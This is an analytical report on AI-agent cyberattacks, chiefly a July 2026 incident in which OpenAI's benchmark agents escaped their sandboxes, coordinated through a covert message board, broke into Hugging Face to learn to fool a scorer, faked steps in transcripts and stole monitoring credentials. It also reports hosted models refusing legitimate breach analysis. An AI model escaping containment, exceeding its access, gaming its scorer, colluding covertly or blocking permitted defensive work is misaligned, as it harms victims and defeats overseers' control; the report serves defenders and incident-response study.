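In September 2026, Adam Meyers, CrowdStrike's head of intelligence, said that the company had tracked "something like 26 agentic adversaries" in the previous 30 days, more than in the whole year before. *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026) quotes the remark from an interview at CrowdStrike's own conference, where the interviewer's studio was a paid media partner. Meyers was counting adversaries rather than intrusions, and one group might have attacked ten companies that month while another attacked none.

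Meyers also described an agent that ran 1,100 commands in 58 minutes, or about one every three seconds. That is about a sixth of the rate assumed in the earlier example, which was two actions a second. Even at that slower rate, the agent would run about 1,350 commands in the 71 minutes that the 1-10-60 rule gives a team to respond.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (NCSC, 2026) found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those the agency had seen. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers combined software built for authorised security testing with cheap open models or illegally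 resold access to commercial ones. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold for later.

The NCSC's finding favours prevention, because a patch stops an attack on a known flaw however fast the attacker moves. Sysdig's case is an example, as attackers had exploited the marimo flaw before. However, the NCSC was assessing attacks by people who mostly used cheap, ready-made tools. Patching known flaws may not be enough against a stronger model that finds a way in nobody knew about.

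### The claim that AI attacks are 47 times faster

The training company SANS has published a much more exact figure. On its page about the July 2026 intrusion, SANS puts the speed of AI attacks at about 47 times human benchmarks for lateral movement and privilege escalation, which means gaining more powerful permissions. Rob T. Lee, its chief of research, explains the number in *Own AI Securely with SANS*, using three sources:

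- Research at MIT, which Lee does not name, in which agents escalated privileges and combined exploits in "seconds to minutes", compared with hours for people.
- A test by the security company Horizon3, whose product NodeZero gained full privileges in about 60 seconds.
- CrowdStrike's 2023 threat-hunting data, in which the average breakout time was 79 minutes.

Lee takes 60 to 79 minutes as the human benchmark and concludes that AI is 120 to 158 times faster. To be conservative, he then halves this and arrives at 47. But 60 to 79 minutes is only 60 to 79 times as long as 60 seconds, so his range is twice what it should be. The 47 doesn't follow from either range, since halving his gives 60 to 79 and halving the correct one gives 30 to about 40.

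The comparison would be flawed even with correct arithmetic, because the two times measure different things. NodeZero's 60 seconds is the time to gain full privileges in a test, while CrowdStrike's 79 minutes is the time to reach a second machine, or break out, in real intrusions. A criminal may spend much of those 79 minutes on another victim or away from the keyboard. The comparison also sets a single test result against an average. Lee mentions that the fastest intruders in the CrowdStrike data broke out in around 7 minutes, which would make NodeZero only about seven times as fast. In 2025, the fastest breakout took 27 seconds, less than half NodeZero's time.

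Lee adds that attackers can already achieve the 47-fold speed-up with public tools such as Metasploit, a collection of ready-made exploits that is much older than today's language models. If so, the figure measures what automation can do and gives little information about AI. Other SANS Institute material applies the figure to AI-driven attack workflows in general, instead of limiting it to two steps. That is misleading, since the attacker in the intrusion that Sysdig recorded took over an hour to reach a second system.

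Hutchins looked for a reliable comparison of AI and human breakout times and found only a couple of marketing pieces that did not show their methods, according to MalwareTech. A fair comparison would require giving people and agents the same network and goal, then publishing the full range of times for both. Until someone does that, the 69 minutes in Sysdig's timeline is more useful to defenders than a claim that AI is some number of times faster than an unspecified human speed.

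### The AI Security Institute's simulated networks

Simulated networks are a fairer test, since every model faces the same task. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, builds these networks and calls them cyber ranges. Its first two were The Last Ones, a company network that takes 32 steps to compromise, and Cooling Tower, a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. A model completes a range if it carries out the whole attack without human help.

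| Range | Model | Full compromises | Active defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | No |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | No |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | No |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | No |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run | No |
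| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | No |

The AI Security Institute stressed that the newer Mythos Preview was a later version of the same model, so capabilities can jump without a new release. With ten attempts each, the difference between three successes and six could be chance, but no earlier model had completed Cooling Tower. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that each doubling of computing at run time brought roughly the same extra progress, with no sign of levelling off.

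Zero Energy is the latest and hardest range. Unlike The Last Ones, it has strong security controls and no route planted for the model to find. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models found their own way through. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the public versions may refuse the same tasks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

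These results have made part of Hutchins's argument out of date. He pointed out in September that Mythos Preview had failed 70% of the time on a deliberately vulnerable network. He put the cost of each success at $8,000 to $42,000 and noted that a criminal could hire several people for that money. Three months later, a newer model succeeded every time on a much harder network, and its fastest run cost less than an hour of most specialists' time. The NCSC's advice has also become more urgent. It called the result "a major step change", and *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that it urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

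Hutchins's other objection, that nobody was defending the network, still applies. The AI Security Institute acknowledged that its earlier ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, and no security team watched Zero Energy either. The tests therefore measure how long a network's protections hold when nobody responds, which is the P in Schwartau's rule.

For Zero Energy, P was at least 5 hours and 18 minutes. A team that takes 70 minutes to investigate and remove an intruder, as the 1-10-60 rule allows, could have missed the agent for four hours and still stopped it before the full compromise. Some harm, such as the theft of a few files, might have come earlier, but the result suggests that strong preventive controls can give human responders useful time, even against one of the best models available. The attacker in Sysdig's case found working credentials on the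 first machine and needed much less time.

A test with defenders would show whether they can use that time. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue that such tests are now necessary because AI has become too capable for simpler ones. They warn that these tests cost more and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. The consulting firm Booz Allen has partly done this by testing models against a defended corporate network, where only Claude Mythos gained full control, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. However, Booz Allen gave the models no supporting software, which real attackers usually have.

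Low cost also makes detection harder to rely on, because an attacker who gets caught can try again. Suppose a security team stops nine out of ten attempts in time. An attacker who makes 12 independent attempts then has about a 72% chance (1 − 0.9¹²) of succeeding at least once. At $50 each, the 12 attempts cost $600. The team can improve its odds by finding how the agent got in each time and closing that route before the next attempt.

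## Hugging Face's response to the July 2026 intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, when the agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to steal the benchmark's solutions. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, both with reduced safeguards, and no person directed their steps.

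Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. OpenAI had missed earlier warnings and did not realise until a week later that the intruders were its own agents. Hugging Face's security software had raised alerts over the weekend, but they did not page anyone. The recorded times suggest that a team working at ordinary human speed could have prevented much of the damage if it had started when the agents got in.

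### From the first file to the clusters

Hugging Face published a short disclosure on 16 July and a detailed timeline on 27 July. According to the timeline's summary, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, from 02:28 UTC on Thursday 9 July to 14:14 on Monday 13 July. The agents spent most of the first two days outside Hugging Face's systems. They took over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public, and used it as a base.

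On Saturday, the agents uploaded a malicious dataset that made one of Hugging Face's servers disclose its files, including credentials. Most of the times below come from OpenAI's technical report, but the time of the administrator access comes from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarises Hugging Face's account.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the first file disclosure |
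|---|---|---|
| 9 July, 02:28 | First recovered action, outside Hugging Face | – |
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent shares 14 working Hugging Face user tokens with the others | – |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server discloses its files | – |
| 11 July, 05:04 | Agents share the credentials from those files | 26 min |
| 11 July, 16:07 | First command runs on a Hugging Face server | 11 h 29 min |
| 11 July, 22:43 | Administrator access to internal clusters | 18 h 5 min |
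| 13 July, 00:50 | Agents download private source code | 44 h 12 min |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recovered action | 57 h 36 min |

OpenAI says the agents took under 13 hours from their first command to gain administrative and host-level access across several clusters, which are groups of servers that run an organisation's programs together. noze reports that the first administrator access took 6 hours and 36 minutes. It also reports that the agents gained administrator rights on several clusters, while OpenAI counts one, plus a highly privileged program that the agents started in another.

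Hugging Face found that the agents accessed no customer content except five datasets, apparently connected with the benchmark's challenges and solutions. OpenAI adds that the agents downloaded four private code repositories. The agents also collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, internal network and messaging service.

### Four starting points for dwell time

| Clock starts at | Hours until the last recovered action |
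|---|---|
| First recovered action | 108 |
| Sharing of the 14 user tokens | 77 |
| First file disclosure | 58 |
| First command on a Hugging Face server | 46 |

These figures include both dwell time and time to contain, because the agents' last action came after Hugging Face had detected them. The longest figure for this intrusion is more than twice the shortest.

The first file disclosure is the best point from which to measure dwell time at Hugging Face. On 9 July the agents were mostly working on other companies' systems, which Hugging Face could not monitor. The user tokens gave them access to individual users' accounts, but not to Hugging Face's own servers. Starting at the first command would be too late, because by then the agents had held live production credentials for 11 hours. Hugging Face seems to count the same way, since its timeline, quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical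 timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, gives roughly two and a half days inside its infrastructure.

The moment of detection is less clear. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, says only that the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week". If that means Monday, the dwell time was between 43 and 58 hours and containment took at most about 14 hours. The dwell time would be shorter if measured to the first automatic alert. Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. But the Journal's text, as OODA Loop reproduces it, says the attack ended two days after the break-in on 11 July. Tom's Hardware probably confused the break-in with its detection.

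The end of containment is easier to date. Responders shut down the vulnerable part of the dataset-processing system and cut off network access, and noze puts the last recovered action shortly after that. Strictly, containment also required Hugging Face to cancel the credentials the agents had copied. The disclosure reports that the company did this but gives no time.

Even 58 hours is only about a sixth of Mandiant's 14-day median dwell time. It would count as a fast detection in a yearly table, although the agents had administrator access for more than 39 of those hours.

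### What "machine speed" meant

The agents took 17,600 actions in 108 hours, an average of 2.7 a minute. Hugging Face described the attack as running at machine speed, but a person at a keyboard could match that average for an hour or so. On Saturday, the busiest day, the agents took 7,677 actions, or 5.3 a minute, compared with 120 a minute for the hypothetical agent in the earlier example.

The agents did not spread especially quickly, either. OpenAI records commands running on several of Hugging Face's servers at 17:58 on Saturday, 1 hour and 51 minutes after the first command. If those servers count as separate systems, breakout took almost four times as long as the 2025 average for criminals.

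The average understates the agents' pace because it covers only the actions that investigators recovered, largely from logs on the agents' outside base, and because it hides short bursts. *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, Hatagale's analysis for the security company SecureLayer7, notes that once the agents had the right credential, they gained administrator access to two clusters within one second of each other.

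Working in parallel and without rest mattered more than any one agent's speed. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were working in separate test environments between 7 and 13 July. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The recovered actions average about 25 per agent. An agent that found a credential could pass it to hundreds of others, which then tried different routes at the same time.

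The attack also lasted the equivalent of 13 eight-hour shifts, including a weekend. The agents slowed down at times, taking 3,779 actions on Thursday but only 1,135 on Friday. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, a repost of an article from The Register, reports that agents also wasted work by repeating steps that had already succeeded, perhaps because they had lost track of what the others were doing.

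Most of the 17,600 actions failed (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face argues that this volume makes such an attack hard to defend against, because the few actions that matter are hidden among thousands that lead nowhere. Hatagale counts 56 actions that moved data out, or 0.3% of the total. An analyst who spent one minute on each recovered action would need 293 hours, or more than seven working weeks.

The flaws were familiar, and Hugging Face says a capable human attacker could have found them. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, quotes the company's conclusion that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". A human attacker might give up after fifty dead ends, so a minor weakness that takes a thousand attempts to find is fairly safe from people, but not from hundreds of agents that keep trying.

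### Alerts that paged nobody

Several parts of Hugging Face's security software detected signs of the attack, and an AI system compared them to separate real threats from noise. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) reports that this system linked the signs but did not rate them as critical, so it did not page the on-call team. noze instead blames a failure to link the signs at all. ZenML's account fits better with Hugging Face's disclosure, which says that linking the signs exposed the compromise.

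Hatagale calls this "an escalation bug, not a blind spot". Elastic, which sells detection software, points out that its rules already target the kinds of behaviour involved. More rules would not have helped Hugging Face if their alerts had also been given a low severity on a Saturday.

Weaker warnings came before the break-in. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* reports that Hugging Face's systems blocked many attempts over several days, but nobody reacted. Security software often logs blocked attempts as routine because the block worked. Rob T. Lee, writing for SANS, says each of the agents' early probes fell below the threshold for escalation.

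Kaspersky recommends raising the severity automatically when the number of events such as failed logins jumps. A single failed login doesn't need attention, but hundreds within ten minutes across four systems probably do. This rule produces more false positives, because a legitimate program with an expired password can also fail to log in hundreds of times.

CrowdStrike's 1-10-60 rule allows a team 71 minutes in total. If an alert had paged someone when the server disclosed its files at 04:38 on Saturday, and the team had met that rule, it would have finished by 05:49. The agents had shared the server's credentials 45 minutes earlier, so the team would have had to cancel those too, but it would still have finished more than ten hours before the first command ran.

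If the alert had come only with that first command, the team would have finished at 17:18, more than five hours before the agents gained administrator access and 31 hours before they downloaded the source code. This assumes that responders could quickly find the right system to shut down and that the agents did not get back in another way. Even if the response had taken several hours longer, the team could have prevented the source code download.

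Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This change alone would not have been enough, because the system had rated the July alerts too low. According to ZenML, the company also added critical alerts for suspicious patterns of behaviour and a tool that flags credentials used from unexpected places.

### Investigating with AI, and the models that refused

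Responders had to work out which machines and credentials the agents had touched. The agents had left code from the benchmark on many of Hugging Face's machines, and it closely resembled rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. Where staff could not tell whether they were looking at benchmark code or a rootkit, they rebuilt the system from a clean copy. They rebuilt about a third of the infrastructure, according to the article that Red Sky Alliance reposted.

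Hugging Face reconstructed the attack by running AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents put the events in order, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from false trails. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days and let it "match the adversary's speed". That is true only of the investigation, because the weekend alerts still had to wait for a person.

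Hugging Face first tried to analyze the intrusion with commercial models that run on their providers' servers. This meant sending the models large amounts of real attack code, and their safeguards blocked the requests. noze identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable, and writes that their safeguards treated analyzing an exploit the same as launching one. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

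The analysis was important for closing off the agents' access. The agents had encoded much of what they stole, so a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the exposed secrets. Hugging Face found the rest after GLM-5.2 helped recover the encoding. Otherwise, the company would have had to find them some other way or replace every credential as a precaution.

The refusals are less likely to have prolonged the attack itself, although The Wall Street Journal credits the Chinese model with helping to end it. The disclosure mentions the refusals only in connection with the log analysis, and according to ZenML, the responders found and closed the agents' way in before that analysis began.

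Hugging Face advises other organisations to test a capable model on their own infrastructure before they need one, and stresses that it is not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. A provider that trusted anyone who claimed to be an incident responder would also help attackers, such as the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign, who posed as security testers. Defenders who already run their own model avoid this problem, though attackers can download the same model. A post-mortem by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, draws on an account from Hugging Face's responders and recommends checking within a month that the chosen model can analyse malicious code during a live response.

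### Would decoy credentials have caught the agents?

A decoy credential is a fake password or token that raises an alert when someone tries to use it. SANS argues that a careful human would ignore one, but that an agent issuing thousands of commands "trips it in the first hour". SANS also reports that Hugging Face's team said they should have had decoys in place.

Whether the claim is plausible depends on when the hour starts. In the first hour after the first recovered action, the agents had not yet entered Hugging Face. They reached its files 50 hours later, and a decoy on its servers could not have caught them before then.

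The agents' behavior once inside supports SANS. OpenAI describes agents testing the credentials they found. They confirmed that the 14 user tokens worked before sharing them, checked a cloud storage key and tried a token for Hugging Face's messaging service. They would probably have tested a fake key in the disclosed files too, though perhaps not within an hour. Although the agents shared the first production credentials after 26 minutes, OpenAI dates the test of the messaging token to more than 16 hours after the first file disclosure. They may have found that token later, however.

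A public decoy might have worked sooner. The agents found the 14 user tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face. A fake token among them could have raised an alert by 09:41 on Friday, a working day, 19 hours before the first file disclosure. But other people also search public data for leaked passwords, so the alert would be weaker evidence of a serious attack than one from a decoy on an internal server.

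Hugging Face already had alerts that nobody responded to, so a decoy credential would have helped only if its alert had paged someone. A team can give decoy alerts the highest severity without expecting many false positives, because nobody has a legitimate reason to use a fake credential. That would have addressed the actual failure, a severity rating that was too low. A decoy would not have protected the real credentials in the same files, because the agents would have copied those too.

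SANS cites no test of its claim that decoys would lead to detection within an hour, so that figure is a guess. The Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem also recommends decoys, on the grounds that current models struggle to tell fake credentials from real ones, but Lee co-wrote it, so the two recommendations are not independent. Agents that share notes could warn each other once one of them recognises a decoy. Even so, decoys are cheap enough to be worth using.

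### Missing barriers and barriers that held

The agents' progress depended on several preventive controls that Hugging Face lacked or had set up badly.

| Weakness | What the agents gained | What Hugging Face changed |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset-processing servers held long-lived secrets | Production credentials in the first disclosed files | New credentials, and less reliance on stored ones |
| Ordinary programs could request their server's cloud credentials | The server's identity | Blocked such requests |
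| No rule stopped highly privileged programs from starting | Control of eleven host machines | Stricter checks on what may start |
| One administrator credential worked on several clusters | Administrator access | Separate credentials for each cluster |
| Programs could read the key that signs identity tokens | The ability to create valid tokens | New signing key |

noze traces the shared administrator credential to a configuration error. It turned a serious intrusion into a much larger one, and fixing it would have slowed the agents however long the alerts went unread.

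Other controls blocked some of what the agents tried. A filter on web addresses rejected an early attempt to reach the service that issues cloud credentials, but the agents then found a route the filter did not cover. Hatagale reports that permissions in Hugging Face's cloud accounts denied every real change the agents attempted there. OpenAI describes one agent that had taken over a server's identity but could not use it to read the cluster's secrets.

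The agents also gained write access to Hugging Face's source code, which could have let them plant malicious code in software that others use. They opened a draft change and, according to OpenAI, got the automated build system to run a small program. But nobody merged the change, and Hugging Face found that its published software was clean. ZenML attributes this outcome to policies on what the build system may run.

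The agents' behaviour also limited the damage. Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the timeline, told Fortune that the agents made every destructive request to the cloud service as a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out. They wanted the benchmark's answers and had no reason to delete data. An intruder who wanted to destroy data would have had more than 39 hours of administrator access to try, and the agent at PocketOS destroyed data in nine seconds.

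## How OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible

OpenAI learned on 20 July 2026 that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a week after Hugging Face shut them out. Its staff had seen agents misbehave in similar ways in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, all before the break-in. Most of the delay came from how people handled these warnings, rather than from the agents' speed.

### A sealed test with one shared service

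The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. Each requires an agent to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software and bring back a string of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI uses the benchmark to measure how well a model can attack before deciding what safeguards the model needs, so OpenAI switches off the filters that would block such work for customers.

The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without a direct internet connection. They still needed to install software, so OpenAI let them reach Artifactory, a program that downloads software packages from the internet and stores copies. This gave the agents two abilities OpenAI had not intended. They could use Artifactory as a message board by leaving files there for other agents to read, and they could exploit flaws in it to make it visit web addresses for them.

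Both began during training, with tasks that OpenAI had accidentally made impossible. On 8 May, an agent needed files from Google Drive but had no internet access. It attacked Artifactory to get online and failed, but left a file there. Four days later, an agent that lacked a different file posted a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes like this and began adding their own.

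ExploitGym probably contains impossible tasks too. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the tasks, or 22%. In July, those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked on a task, the more likely they were to join the board.

### Warnings from May to July

Agents first reached the internet through Artifactory on 26 May. Around the same time, an internal team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. OpenAI does not say which team noticed, whom the team told or whether anyone made a decision about the findings.

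On 26 June at 20:15 UTC, agents in an ExploitGym run used another flaw to gain administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which ones respond. Responders traced the sweep to the ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory to leave messages for one another and to get into the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not have to stop.

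This was good detection work. The alert came less than 28 hours after the agents had gained administrator rights, and the responders identified the right source, although OpenAI says it did not find the stolen rights until 5 July. OpenAI does not explain the advice to continue. Perhaps the source was reassuring, because a hacking test should produce scanning and exploiting. But the agents' task was to attack the software assigned to them, and it did not permit them to explore OpenAI's research network.

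The run continued, and on 29 June the agents began running their own programs inside Artifactory. They used it so heavily that it crashed late on 4 July. While investigating the outage the next day, responders found the agents' programs and an administrator account that nobody at OpenAI had created. They took Artifactory offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running early on 6 July. The rebuild wiped the message board and blocked the flaw that had given the agents administrator rights.

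OpenAI resumed the evaluations on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, an agent reached the internet through the rebuilt Artifactory. That afternoon, agents set up a new message board by creating folders whose names were the messages.

The 5 July response was quick and thorough by the standards of a server break-in. It closed the hole the agents had used, but Artifactory still connected the sandboxes to one another and to the internet. Those connections were a greater risk because OpenAI restarted the same kind of agents, with the same tasks and the same reason to look for another hole.

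### How the link to Hugging Face came out

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was affected.

By then, the agents had turned back to OpenAI's own systems. On Sunday 19 July at 12:03 UTC, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual requests from accounts connected with Artifactory. Nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face. While investigating, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service. They contacted Hugging Face about the credentials on 20 July.

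Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials because its attacker had stolen them. Its investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes this exchange as the moment when OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

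OpenAI therefore learned of the break-in at Hugging Face from an alert set off by the agents' separate attack on OpenAI itself, six days after their last recovered action at Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of its role only when Hugging Face followed up the server address. Hugging Face also detected the intrusion before OpenAI did, although OpenAI could have read the agents' commands and reasoning from the start.

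### 54 days or 11 days

The alert on 19 July came 54 days after agents first got onto the internet through Artifactory on 26 May, almost four times Mandiant's median dwell time of 14 days. It came 11 days after agents got out of the rebuilt environment on 8 July, slightly less than the median. But OpenAI's own tool raised the alert, so the closer comparison is Mandiant's median for intrusions that victims find themselves, which is 9 days, shorter than either count.

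Counting 54 days, from 26 May, treats everything since then as one compromise. That is reasonable because the agents kept abusing the same service and passed their methods on to one another. But according to Willison, the persistent research model behind most of the July attack did not start training until 11 June, so the agents of 26 May were not the ones that broke into Hugging Face. Counting 11 days treats the rebuild as a fresh start. That is generous to OpenAI, because the research model had trained while agents could use Artifactory as a message board and a way onto the internet, and its agents found replacements for both within two days of the restart. Counting from the first attack on Artifactory, on 8 May, gives 72 days.

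If detection means a person first noticing something wrong, none of these figures is a dwell time. By that standard, OpenAI detected the forbidden internet access within days at most, the port sweep on 27 June, and the stolen administrator rights on 5 July, nine days after the agents gained them. A security team that reported only its dwell time could count the 27 June alert as a success, even though agents were still misbehaving 22 days later.

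The slow part was escalation. Three groups at OpenAI each knew part of what was happening.

| Group | Message board | Forbidden internet access | Administrator rights over Artifactory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, late May | Saw an agent using it | Saw it | Agents did not have them yet |
| On-call responders, 27 June | Identified it | Not reported | Not reported |
| Leaders of the 5 July response | Not aware of it | Had not grasped what it meant | Confirmed them |

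On 5 July, eight days after on-call responders identified the message board, the leaders in the last row decided how to respond. Had they known about the board, they would have had reason to treat the agents as a group that could share whatever it learned, and to ask what the next batch would do. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring also failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation.

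The agents' speed had little to do with this failure. They obtained the first files from Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, two weeks after the on-call staff had let the run continue and more than six weeks after the first sighting. A warning from the June responders could have taken a week to reach someone able to stop the evaluations and still have arrived in time. Stopping the June run alone would not have prevented the July attack, which came from later runs, but it would have given OpenAI a reason to fix the environment before starting them.

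Getting warnings to the right people may have been only part of the problem. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times article, reports that two employees had e-mailed top executives about weak security months before the attack. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. If this is accurate, a general warning reached people with the authority to act, but they prioritized the release schedule, and better alerts would not change that decision.

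OpenAI has accepted part of the criticism. Its technical report says that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, says that they "should have". The table of key events at the end of the technical report omits the late-May sighting and the 27 June alert, which appear only in the main text.

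### Containing a model

OpenAI had to stop the runs, cancel credentials, rebuild systems and lock away the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A company can contain a human intruder by cutting off their access, but an agent is a running copy of a model, and anyone who has the weights can start another. The next agent can also use whatever the last one left behind.

Stopping the runs was not enough. On 19 July, agents based on a different research model, in a separate evaluation, found material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, including code for forging access tokens and the key that Artifactory used to sign them. The new agents used these to make a working administrator token. Deleting administrator accounts does not help against an agent that can forge a new token whenever it needs one, so the defender has to replace the key.

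| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 19 July, 17:37 UTC | Began stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories used for messages and blocked ExploitGym from starting |
| 23 July | Had reports that everything using the research model's family had shut down, and locked the weights |
| 25 July | Stopped all training and use of the research model |
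| 29 July | Shut down one more version from the same family |

OpenAI also wiped and reinstalled the machines it knew the agents had compromised, and started to rebuild the whole cluster, including its database and storage.

The first step came 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert, nearly five times the 71 minutes that CrowdStrike's 1-10-60 rule allows for a complete response. The alert had fired at about five on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. Between the alert and that first step, the agents did much of their damage inside the company. At 14:43 they stole credentials that let them read 956 stored secrets. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) points out that these secrets included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. By 15:59 the agents had full control of a host machine, and at 16:48 one of them created a new administrator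 account.

A faster response would have made a difference here, because a team that met the 1-10-60 rule would have finished at 13:14, an hour and a half before the agents read the secrets. The monitoring tool's credentials might also have let agents interfere with later alerts, although OpenAI does not report that they tried.

It is harder to say when containment was complete. The agents in this evaluation could probably do no further harm after 20 July, when OpenAI blocked ExploitGym and cut the sandboxes off from outside networks. Making sure that nobody could start the same model again took several days longer. OpenAI (2026) announced on 28 July that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model, and the next day it shut down another version from the same family that it had missed. OpenAI does not report any harm from that version, but the company was still finding copies ten days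 after the alert. An organisation that wants to contain a model quickly therefore needs a list of every saved version and every model derived from it.

OpenAI could at least find and lock them all, because it had never released the research model. Nobody could do this with an open-weight model that thousands of people had downloaded, so containment would have to rely on credentials, networks and the machines the agents run on.

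### How many agents took part

The best evidence on the scale of the attack comes from outside OpenAI. Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour with Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, about 1,200 used the message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. But of 533 agents active on the board around the time the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

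A defender would therefore have learned much more from the board than from any single run. One agent's transcript would have looked like a persistent model struggling with a hard task, whereas the board showed hundreds of supposedly isolated agents handing out assignments. Within hours of the board's first message, more than 50 agents had posted over a thousand messages on it. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

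The investigators also found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer, rather than to steal answers, which was the usual explanation. The agents did not need to steal answers because they had found a way to produce the flags within hours of setting up the board. But they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

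Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including every central coordinator of the attack that the investigators had identified, stopped because their runs ended. The investigators do not know why the runs ended. Activity against Hugging Face then dropped sharply, more than a day before Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents and a week before OpenAI's alert, so luck partly limited the damage.

Greenblatt and the METR investigators describe several limits to these findings. They spent six days at OpenAI and relied on about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board that the company gave them. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. Those agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. It made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.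 At least 96 transcripts also contained steps that the agents under investigation had faked, though the investigators found only small tests of the technique.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report. It also set the period they examined, from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response. The investigators' work independently supports the figures of 1,200 and 700 agents, but the account of who saw each warning and what they decided comes almost entirely from OpenAI. CrowdStrike checked some of OpenAI's main findings, but OpenAI had brought it in as an adviser. More evidence may emerge, since Sabin reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states have asked it to preserve documents.

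### The limits OpenAI added

On 20 July, OpenAI cut off the sandboxes' access to Artifactory, and later removed it from that environment. The earlier repair, on 5 and 6 July, blocked a known flaw and lasted about two days. Cutting off access also prevents agents from exploiting undiscovered flaws in Artifactory.

The longer-term measures in OpenAI's plan follow the same reasoning:

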